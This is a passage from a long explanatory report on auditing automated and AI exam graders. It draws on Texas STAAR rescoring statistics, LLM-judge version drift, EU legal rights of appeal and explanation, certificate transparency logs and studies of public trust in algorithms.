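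That reasoning is sound for one essay, but for a large number of essays, a panel of experts could establish whether the engine or the human scorers were usually closer to the standard. The court held that the districts had no evidence that the state's education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers, but it didn't find that the engine was accurate.

### What the Texas numbers can prove

The agency's 0.5% and the districts' 35% measure different things. In 2026, districts requested rescores of about 2% of the reading tests, and the state raised the scores of about 0.4% of all reading tests. Treating 0.4% as the error rate assumes that every test outside that 2% was scored correctly, while using 35% assumes that Dallas chose its tests at random. Both figures could be unchanged even if the engine had scored 10% of all tests too low, as long as districts submitted few of those tests.

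Many scores can also rise on appeal when a grader is right on average. In the random sample from spring 2024, the engine's score for an essay's ideas matched the final human score about 54% of the time, and the average scores were very close, so people would have scored roughly 23% of the essays higher and another 23% lower. If the agency had rescored the whole sample and ignored every decrease, roughly 23% of the scores would have risen. This is close to the 28% of requests that had succeeded by late July 2025, although the engine may have changed between the two dates and the agency may handle rescores differently.

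For the same reason, it means little that nearly 90% of the districts that asked for rescores in 2026 had at least one score rise. If each request has a 21% chance of success, a district that submits ten tests has about a 90% chance of at least one increase.

The engine had given 58% of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. The districts can point out that most of the corrected scores came from the engine. The agency can reply that people score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were about twice as likely as the engine's to be raised.

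But human scorers often grade the harder answers. In the 2024 report, two human scorers were 12 percentage points less likely to agree on essays where the engine had low confidence than on a random sample. So a new scorer will change more of those scores even if the first scorer was careful.

The split also omits how many of the requests concerned scores from the engine. If all 13,300 increases came from the districts' requests, the success rates would depend on that missing figure:

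| Share of requests first scored by the engine | Success rate, engine scores | Success rate, human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

Compared with human scores, the engine's scores were less likely, equally likely or more likely to rise, depending on the row. The agency could settle this by publishing the missing figure. That figure would only be a success rate among tests that districts chose, so neither side could infer an error rate from it.

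Even the growth in requests is uncertain. KSAT reports 2,758 requests statewide in spring 2024, but Dallas alone asked the agency to review more than 4,600 answers that year. Perhaps the state counted tests while Dallas counted individual answers, since each reading test has three.

The third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary variation. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's score for ideas in third-grade essays differed from the human score by two or more points only about 7% of the time. A district that picked out every surprising zero could still have 85% of its appeals succeed, even if the engine were fairly accurate. A zero for ideas also means a zero for spelling and grammar, so correcting one mistake can add several points. An auditor should look at the third-grade essays first, especially the automatic zeros.

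The agency's random sample, in which people scored more than 900,000 answers, is much better evidence than the appeals, and the engine did well on it by the agency's criteria. But the company that built the engine wrote the report, some of the same answers had helped to retrain the engine, and the engine was compared with ordinary scorers rather than an expert panel. The report also doesn't include how many students wrongly passed or how many wrongly failed. An independent random re-grade of whole tests, including automatic zeros, would provide both numbers.

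One of the districts' complaints would apply even if the engine scored as well as a person. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of Alpine, a small West Texas district, objects that the ratings treat scores as exact. If two careful scorers often differ by a point, a rating system where one point can separate a pass from a fail needs to allow for that difference.

### Automatic rescoring one point below the line

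Texas now has a person rescore a student's essay, without waiting for a request, whenever the student is one point short of the next of the state's four performance levels. The district pays nothing. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the agency began with the December 2025 high school exams, before the law required it. House Bill 8 requires people to rescore certain reading tests automatically from the 2027–28 school year, when new tests are due to replace STAAR.

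Having the agency check tests that fall one point short helps students whose families would never risk $50 on an appeal, and it directs human effort to the scores most likely to change an outcome. It also changed which tests districts sent in. One district told KSAT that it had submitted tests that were two points short because the agency was already checking those one point short. The 2025 and 2026 success rates cover different groups of tests, so the fall from 28% to about 21% doesn't show that scoring improved.

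The check is one-sided because it rescores only students who fall just short of a level. Suppose 1,000 students are one point below a level and 1,000 have exactly the score they need, and a fresh scorer would raise a fifth of the scores in each group and lower another fifth. Rescoring only the first group moves 200 more students up to the level, even though the original scoring was fair on average. Rescoring the second group as well would move 200 down, leaving the total unchanged.

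Erring in the student's favour is reasonable for a reading test, but a certificate to give medicines is different because a generous mistake can harm patients. Staff in the medicines scheme review scores from 67 to 73, a range that covers both sides of the pass mark.

Checking quickly is as important as checking the right cases. Arlington's school district submitted 4,370 rescore requests on time in 2025. The Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that the agency told the district in late July that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of the August ratings. The district believed five of its schools received lower ratings than they deserved. According to The Austin Chronicle, 38 Arlington schools got higher scores in December, four months after the public had seen the old ones.

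### Finding the people who didn't appeal

In summer 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, read her pupils' essays from the state's MCAS tests alongside their preliminary scores and thought the scores looked wrong. The district reported the problem to the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, traced it to a temporary technical fault in its AI scoring. NBC10 Boston reported in October that the fault had affected about 1,400 essays and that the state had notified 145 districts. Cognia corrected the scores before the state released the final results.

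Massachusetts already had people re-read about 10% of the computer-scored essays. A random 10% of the roughly 750,000 essays would have been 75,000, including about 140 with faulty scores. Those 140 would have lowered the overall agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. If the fault lasted only a day or two, comparing agreement rates by day would probably have revealed it.

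An operator can look for faults in its grader by tracking successful appeals. For each one, it should record the question, the date, the grader's version and the reason for the appeal. If a question normally has three successful appeals a month, ten or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months. An operator that watches 20 such questions and treats ten appeals as an alarm would get a false alarm about once every four years, which is acceptable for finding a fault early. After an alarm, experts should re-grade a random sample of similar answers from people who didn't appeal.

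The Texas agency does something like this for very short typed answers, which its essay engine doesn't score. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that content experts had looked for acceptable answers that the original rules rejected. If the right answer was "first", for example, they might also accept "ferst". About 27,200 students, 1.7% of those whose exams were reviewed, received more credit without having to request it. That was about twice as many as gained from rescoring in spring 2026. Again, the agency didn't lower anyone's score.

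### Reviews of marking in England

In England, human examiners mark GCSEs and A levels, and a school can ask the exam board to review a mark. Unlike in Texas, the grade can go down, so the school needs the candidate's consent. The board normally returns the fee if the grade changes.

The reviewer sees the original marks and may change them only to correct a marking error. If an essay received 14 and another examiner could reasonably have given it 16, the 14 stands. This stops candidates from appealing repeatedly in search of a generous examiner, but a reviewer who sees the first mark may be reluctant to call it wrong. An operator could avoid that by having the reviewer mark the answer blind, then look at the original mark and decide whether it was defensible.

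Excluding 2020, when an algorithm helped to set grades without exams, Ofqual's recent figures have been fairly steady. Schools challenge roughly one grade in 20, and exam boards change between a fifth and a quarter of those, or about 1% of all grades. Very few grades go down. Schools tend to challenge grades that are just below a boundary, where losing a mark or two rarely lowers the grade.

Like the Texas figures, that 1% is not an error rate. On the English literature paper discussed earlier, nearly half the pupils did not get the grade senior examiners would have given. Most of those grades would probably stand on review, because a reasonable examiner could have given each mark. If an operator reports that only 1% of its grades change on appeal, the figure may reflect its appeal rules more than its accuracy.

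### Legal rights to a review and an explanation

In the European Union, some appeal rights come from law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

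Courts have made it harder for an operator to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. In *SCHUFA*, in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An exam company whose AI scores decide almost every certificate could be in a similar position. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

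In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The court had earlier ruled in *Nowak* that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, so candidates can generally ask for a copy.

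The EU AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. If a decision relied on a high-risk AI system and seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the Act lets that person ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision, but it doesn't entitle the person to a new grade. Candidates probably can't rely on it before 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to that date.

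Both laws mainly protect individuals. A cloud company that fails an automated security check can't use Article 22, so it depends on its contract or the certifier's own rules. International standards for accredited certifiers require an appeals process and bar anyone who took part in the original decision from deciding the appeal.

None of these rights guarantees a careful review. An auditor can test the reviewers by asking recruited candidates to appeal 40 fails, 20 of which are wrong according to the reference grades. If the reviewers uphold 18 of those 20, the right to a human review gives candidates little protection against wrong fails.

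## Checking again after changes, and withdrawing certificates

An audit measures one version of a grader on the people who applied at the time. Suppose an auditor finds in January that version 2.4 of the medicines grader meets its error-rate ceilings. By June the operator may have switched to a newer model, candidates may be sharing phrases that earn easy marks, and a large employer may have sent 1,000 untrained workers to sit the exam. Any of these changes could push an error rate over its ceiling while the operator keeps showing buyers the January report.

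### How much graders change between versions

A newer model can grade far more harshly than the one it replaces. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review papers submitted to an AI conference and measured the share each rated worth accepting. That share fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to Opus 5.5 (September 2026) on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Running the same version twice on about 24 papers changed at most five verdicts.

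Human reviewers favoured accepting papers in that smaller sample 31% of the time, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't eliminate the difference between them. The conference hadn't made its decisions yet, so Guo couldn't tell which version was right more often. But an operator who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 and kept the same pass mark would have gone from passing most applicants to failing most of them.

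Newer models aren't always harsher. *LLM Judges as Raters* had old and new models score the same 977 Brazilian student essays:

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

An operator that followed the Sonnet updates would have become more generous and then much stricter, without any change in the essays.

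A model can also stop distinguishing good work from bad after an update. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that one updated Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the fault. The same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, which is a reason to test a grader on answers from the exam it will grade.

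Some updates do little harm. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o and several changes to the prompt, and found agreement of at least 0.81 and mostly above 0.9. An operator still has to run this kind of comparison to learn whether its own update does little harm.

Results can change even when the model stays the same. When Guo ran Opus 4.6 with a single line in place of the software's standard instructions, the share of papers it favoured accepting fell from 82% to 57%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that tests still need repeating when a model's temperature (its deliberate randomness) is set to zero. Small rounding differences and unannounced updates by the supplier can also change its output.

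### Comparing two versions of the medicines grader

Before replacing a grader, the operator should record every part of the old version, including the software that runs the model. Some model names refer to whatever version the supplier currently provides, so the name may not identify the version used. The operator also needs to save the old version's scores on the comparison answers while the model is still available. During the *LLM Judges as Raters* study, a supplier cut off access to one of the 12 models.

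Suppose the operator wants to replace version 2.4 with version 2.5. The auditor sends both versions the same 300 unfit and 300 fit answers, drawn to resemble real candidates' work:

| | Unfit answers | Fit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions passed | 12 | 268 |
| Only 2.4 passed | 3 | 2 |
| Only 2.5 passed | 18 | 20 |
| Both versions failed | 267 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

Version 2.5 has a false-pass rate of 10%, twice that of 2.4, while its false-fail rate has dropped from 10% to 4%. With 10,000 candidates, of whom 2,000 should fail, it would pass 200 unfit workers instead of 100 and fail 320 fit ones instead of 800. At the costs the agencies estimated earlier, the total harm would rise from $1.12 million to about $1.73 million. The operator might still advertise 2.5 as an improvement, because it agrees with the reference grades on 93% of the answers, slightly more than the 92.5%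 for 2.4.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions disagreed on 21 unfit answers, and version 2.5 was more lenient on 18 of them. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 600 comparisons. The auditor should also run each version twice, as in the stress tests.

A new pass mark may solve the problem. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. If the new version scores everyone higher by a similar amount, the operator can adjust the scale. If it ranks answers differently, the operator has to score them again, because no adjustment can restore the old order. If it gives nearly everyone the same score, the operator shouldn't use the new version. For version 2.5, the auditor could choose a pass mark using half the answers and check both error rates on the other half.

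Adjustment has limits, though. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest low-cost model in *LLM Judges as Raters* wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-graded essays cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still gave the wrong result on about a quarter of the essays.

The comparison must also count answers that the new version refuses to grade. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in AI judges, and a content filter blocked a few of the test items. In the medicines exam, a filter could similarly block answers about overdoses, and leaving those answers out would hide the new version's failure to grade them.

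### What should trigger a new audit

The operator and the auditor should agree on the triggers before either sees any results. For the medicines exam, they might choose these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The operator changes the underlying model | A full sealed test before release |
| The operator changes the prompt, settings or code | A paired comparison, then a new audit if the number of unfit answers that pass rises by more than 6 in 300 |
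| The average score on 100 stored answers moves by more than 2 points in a month | The operator pauses certificates and looks for the cause |
| The pass rate moves by more than 5 points but the stored answers' scores don't | Experts re-grade a new random sample |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | Blind re-grading of recent decisions |

The monthly check can use a small sample. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. But a stable average score doesn't prove that the false-pass rate is stable, because harsher grading of good answers can offset more lenient grading of bad ones.

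Re-scoring stored answers also helps separate a change in the grader from a change in the candidates. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends it for this reason, and notes that human scoring programmes already do this, calling it "trend scoring". If the stored answers get the same scores as before but the pass rate jumps, the candidates have probably changed. They may be better trained, or may have learned what the grader rewards.

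The auditor can't tell which from the stored answers, because people wrote them before the trick spread. Experts have to grade some recent answers. The auditor should then add some of these to the stored set, so that it still represents the people taking the exam.

Checking on a fixed schedule, like the one FedRAMP sets for its automated checks, can catch unannounced changes, but an operator that plans a change should test it before any candidate receives a grade from it. If someone finds a fault later, experts can re-grade the affected cases using the answers and version numbers that the contract requires the operator to keep.

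### Public logs for website certificates

Website security certificates offer a way to watch a certifier between audits. A browser uses a site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site and set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates automatically and in very large numbers.

The check follows a fixed rule and involves no AI judgement. The certificate authority might ask an applicant to put a random value in the public settings of their domain (the site's address). If the value is there, the applicant controls the domain and gets the certificate.

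Certification can go wrong even when the rule is simple, and attackers can break into a certificate authority. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* says public logging of certificates began in 2013, after several failures that included a 2011 breach at the certificate authority DigiNotar. Certificate authorities were already audited, but the website of the logging project, Certificate Transparency, explains that these audits tended to examine operating practices and past performance rather than technical correctness. A wrong certificate could go unnoticed for a long time.

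Logging is now part of issuing a certificate:

1. The certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and creates a draft certificate, which browsers won't accept.
2. It sends the draft to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The certificate authority attaches the timestamps to the final certificate.
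4. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps.
5. Monitoring services read the logs and alert domain owners to certificates in their name.

The logs are append-only, so a log's operator can add entries but can't delete or change old ones without detection. Software hashes each certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing an old certificate would change that final hash. Anyone can confirm that a certificate is in a log of a million entries with about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

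Anyone can run a monitor, but it only helps if someone reads the alerts. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused them. Cloudflare learned about the certificates from outsiders, even though it runs a log-monitoring service. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare's explanation that it had too many alerts to review by hand and hadn't turned on alerts for every domain.

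### How browser makers withdrew trust

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust, so they can make an unreliable authority's certificates nearly useless. In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security weaknesses there.

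Google removed trust in stages. In April 2018 Chrome was due to stop accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 almost all the rest. Website owners who had done nothing wrong had to replace their certificates, and many didn't. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) reports that well over 1% of the million most popular sites still used affected certificates that October, although replacements were free. Mozilla postponed the change in Firefox to avoid disrupting users.

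Chrome's later decision about Entrust was easier on certificate holders. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. From November, Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates but keep accepting existing ones. Such a cut-off is practical because the timestamp comes from the log, so Entrust couldn't backdate a certificate to avoid the ban. Google used the same method against two other certificate authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025).

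In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the industry's rules and admitted that its attempt to fix the problem had led it to issue more faulty certificates. Correcting an AI grader could easily introduce new errors too, so the auditor should test the correction on new cases before certification resumes.

### What an AI-graded scheme could copy

The medicines scheme could publish an append-only log of every decision, with a case number, the date, the grader's version, the result and a hash of the stored answer. The auditor would have a complete list to sample from, and could confirm that an answer the operator hands over is the one that was graded. If version 2.5 turned out faulty, any employer could look up whether a worker's certificate came from it.

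The log shouldn't contain candidates' names or answers. People who fail an exam have good reason to keep that private, and the law may entitle them to have personal data erased, but entries in an append-only log can't be erased. If the log contained hashed names, an employer could hash the names of all its staff and look for matches. To prevent this, the operator could add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and give that number only to the candidate. The log could name companies and AI models, because their certificates raise fewer privacy problems.

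The harder difference is that recognising a false pass takes judgement. Website owners know whether they asked for a certificate, so they can recognise a false one immediately. But an entry that reads "case 4,812, pass" doesn't show whether the candidate was fit, and the candidate may not know either. A log can therefore expose certificates that the operator issued outside its normal process, or records that it changed later, but experts still have to re-grade a sample to find false passes.

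Enforcement would also be weaker than on the web. A browser checks every certificate automatically, while a care agency may accept a printed one without looking it up. A few browser makers can shut a certificate authority out of most of the web. An accreditor would have similar power over an exam operator only if employers insisted on accredited certificates.

### Responding to a failed audit

A failed audit can lead to anything from a correction to the withdrawal of every certificate, and each response can hurt people who did nothing wrong:

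| Response | When it makes sense | Cost to blameless applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grader | After any confirmed fault | New candidates wait while the operator fixes and retests it |
| Re-grade affected cases | When the fault may have changed results | Holders face weeks of uncertainty |
| Suspend certificates | When someone could get hurt before re-grading ends | Fit workers may lose shifts |
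| Withdraw certificates | When re-grading shows that a holder should have failed, or nobody can re-grade the case | Fit workers may have to retake the exam |
| Notify relying parties | As soon as there is good reason to doubt a certificate | Employers may distrust fit workers |

Suppose the operator had released version 2.5 without comparing it to 2.4, and an auditor found the fault three months later, after the grader had assessed 2,500 candidates. By then the grader would have issued 1,970 certificates, 50 of them to unfit workers.

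If the operator withdrew them all, 1,920 fit workers would lose their certificates. At the earlier estimate of $400 each, that would cost them $768,000. If the operator went back to version 2.4 for the retakes, about 190 of these workers would fail, because that version wrongly fails one fit candidate in ten.

It would be much kinder to run all 1,970 answers through version 2.4 and have experts re-grade only those it fails. Going by the earlier comparison, it would fail about 163 answers, 30 from unfit workers and 133 from fit ones. Re-grading them would take about 54 expert hours. After the operator withdrew the 30 wrong certificates, about 1% of the rest would still be wrong, below the 2% ceiling. The experts should also check a random sample of the other certificates, since the estimate comes from a small test.

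The operator could suspend those 163 certificates during the re-grading, or ask employers to supervise the workers whenever they give medicines. Supervision would let the 133 fit workers keep earning. But if an answer contained a potentially fatal dose, the operator should suspend that worker's certificate the same day.

Very short deadlines can also cause harm. In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks for control of a domain. According to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*, the error affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, and industry rules required DigiCert to revoke some of the certificates within 24 hours. Some customers that ran critical infrastructure couldn't replace theirs in time without interrupting services. One customer applied for a court order to stop the revocation,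 and DigiCert extended the deadline to 120 hours after consulting browser makers (DigiCert, 2024).

An operator could instead follow the Entrust example by issuing no new certificates and leaving the old ones valid. Every fit worker would keep their certificate, but so would 50 unfit workers, possibly for years. A compromise is to make the old certificates expire sooner, so that everyone affected takes a free new exam within, say, six months. This suits low-stakes schemes better than one that protects patients.

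Whatever the operator chooses, its notice to employers should cover only the certificates in doubt and explain that the grading was at fault, not the workers. The operator should pay for retakes and lost wages. If the fault made the grader too harsh, the operator should also re-grade the people who failed, since they may have missed out on work.

The operator can limit the damage in this way only if it kept the answers. If it deleted them, or if the evidence was never genuine, as alleged in Delve's case, nobody can tell which certificate holders are qualified without testing everyone again.

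## How public trust in automated grading is won and lost

An operator that withdraws 30 certificates and tells every employer why may lose business to a competitor that never looked for mistakes. Auditors similarly worry that publishing accurate error rates could put people off a grader that is better than the examiners it replaced. Experiments on algorithms that make mistakes and studies of certification labels provide some evidence on how justified these worries are.

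### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which 2,367 people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted real students' percentile rank among their classmates. Some watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then bet on either the model or themselves for ten more forecasts, earning $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

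People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and almost twice as large in another about airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

Some of the participants' loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Its admissions forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which is poor for a model the instructions called sophisticated. But the human forecasts were off by about 27, so betting on them was still a mistake. Participants also judged the two unequally. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

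*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite result. In its six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating something about an image and forecasting which songs would be popular.

The two results may be consistent. Before seeing any forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human. People seem to start with fairly high trust in an algorithm and lower it quickly when they see it err, and an audit report shows them the errors all at once.

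Both teams found that people favour an algorithm less when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Examiners may therefore be harder to convince than candidates, who never mark their own papers.

A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An exam scheme can't let candidates adjust their own scores, but an appeal or a staff review of scores near the pass mark gives people some control over the result. This may reassure candidates in the same way, but this is a guess.

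### Whether a label makes people trust AI

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how much they would trust AI systems in low-stakes uses, such as recommending music, and high-stakes ones, such as medical diagnosis. They then showed the same people a real certification label and asked again. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

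This design probably exaggerates the effect. The same people answered the same question twice within 15 minutes, and the main new information was a label, so many could guess what the researchers expected. The systems were also hypothetical, and nobody lost anything by trusting a bad one.

A stronger design gives the label to only some people. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) did this with 128 people in the first of three experiments, and again found that a label raised trust and willingness to use the AI. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less, which could hurt a good grader that nobody has audited yet.

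But *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered study, found that seals generally made no difference to trust. They raised it only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites another null result and discusses a possible explanation, that a label adds nothing once a system seems trustworthy enough to have passed a "tipping point".

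People say certification matters to them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advice called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of people named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Professionals may agree less about who should certify, since those interviewed in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) were divided between self-certification and third-party certification.

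A certification label seems to matter less after people have used the system. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of a study called *Certified But Imperfect*, describes 644 people using an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those who thought the AI was certified trusted it about 11% more. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and poor performance disappointed people more if the system was certified. If this second-hand account is right, an operator with an unreliable grader gains little from a certificate once customers can see the grader's mistakes.

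Customers often can't see grading errors, though. The people in that study could learn from experience how good the AI was, but a care agency that hires a certified worker may never learn that the worker should have failed.

### England's calculated grades in 2020

England provides a real example of trust collapsing within days. The government cancelled the summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to calculate grades instead. The model was not an AI grader, and there were no exam scripts for it to mark. For most A-level classes, it worked like this:

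1. Teachers proposed a grade for each candidate and ranked the school's candidates in each subject.
2. The model took the school's grades in that subject from the previous three years.
3. It adjusted them if this year's candidates had done better or worse in earlier exams than past candidates had.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 history candidates, and after the adjustment the model predicts 10% A, 30% B, 40% C, 15% D and 5% U (a fail). The top two candidates get an A, even if five in this year's class deserve one. The candidate ranked last gets a U, even if the teachers are sure everyone would have passed.

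The model did not use teachers' proposed grades in larger classes, combined them with past results in smaller ones, and used them alone in classes of about five or fewer. Teachers tended to grade generously, so candidates in small classes had an advantage. Private schools have more small classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with about 2 points at comprehensive schools.

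According to Ofqual's figures for results day, 13 August, the model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. The share of candidates with a C or better was 10.4 percentage points below what teachers had proposed among poorer candidates, compared with 8.3 points among the richest group. Part of that gap may have arisen because teachers were more generous in their proposals for poorer candidates.

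On average, the grades looked reasonable. About 28% were A or A*, slightly more than the year before. The teachers' proposed grades would have pushed that share far above any normal year. Ofqual had also tested the model on the 2019 results. But teachers hadn't ranked the 2019 candidates, so Ofqual ranked them by their real exam marks, which made the model look more accurate than it could be with teachers' estimated rankings.

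A candidate who had lost a university place had little reason to care about the average. A strong student could get a lower grade because earlier students at the same school had done badly. Schools could tell candidates which grades their teachers had proposed, so hundreds of thousands of downgrades looked like mistakes to the candidates who received them. Some probably were mistakes and others corrected generous proposals, but no candidate could prove which kind theirs was, because no exam had taken place.

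The appeals process made things worse. Candidates couldn't appeal directly or challenge their teachers' ranking. Two days after the results, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave way. Each candidate received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, and the share of A and A* grades rose to more than 38%.

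The reversal only raised grades, so it is weak evidence that people prefer a teacher's judgement to a model's. They might have objected if teachers had lowered some grades. The reversal does show that a system can get close to the right national results and still lose public trust if individuals can't see how their grade relates to their own work.

An AI grader at least scores the candidate's own answer, but its operator could still repeat Ofqual's mistake by adjusting scores until each training centre's pass rate matches its past rate. This would make the overall results look stable while failing good candidates from weak centres.

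### Accuracy, fair procedure and correction

Operators can try to earn trust by making fewer mistakes, treating applicants fairly, or correcting mistakes in public. The evidence that these approaches work is uneven, and an operator that does one well may still neglect the others.

Accuracy builds trust when people can observe it. *Certified But Imperfect* found that reliability had the strongest effect on trust, and people who can see how accurate different AI systems are tend to avoid the bad ones. But a candidate sees only one grade, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants abandoned the more accurate forecaster after seeing its mistakes. A more accurate grader probably earns little extra trust unless someone measures the improvement and explains it.

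The evidence that fair procedures build trust is less direct. People accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily when they had some control over it, they cared who issued a seal, and the weak appeal rights in England clearly added to the anger. But none of these findings isolates the effect of a fair procedure on trust in a grader. A fair procedure could also win trust that the grader doesn't deserve, for example if staff decide every appeal politely and within a week while the grader keeps passing half of the unfit candidates.

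The evidence is weakest for the idea that visibly correcting errors builds trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile once some were wrong, but this finding doesn't show whether correcting a label restores trust. Real cases are ambiguous too. The jump in Texas rescore requests could reflect less trust in the scores, more trust in the rescoring, or just more publicity.

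An operator should still correct its mistakes in public, because the people it graded wrongly need the right result and employers need to know which certificates to doubt, but it shouldn't expect praise for doing so. Corrections also won't restore trust in a grader that keeps making the same kind of error, since each new correction reminds people of the last one.

### Trust without reading the evidence

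People can also trust too easily. Few of the companies that accepted security reports from Delve's customers seem to have asked how the reports were produced. In *Certified But Imperfect*, people who had not yet seen an AI do anything were slightly less vigilant towards it if they thought it was certified.

The label in Scharowski and colleagues' study covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but had no measure of how often the AI was right. Some people in the 12 interviews noticed this and warned that the label could encourage "blind trust". One said of such notices, "I often just don't read that message." Only 55% of the people surveyed thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 81% preferred an AI that had it.

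A label also can't warn people about a bad grader. A scheme without a label may have failed an audit, or it may never have had one, for example because its operator is new and can't afford it. A public register would let people tell the difference by listing every audit the scheme has started, including those it failed or abandoned.

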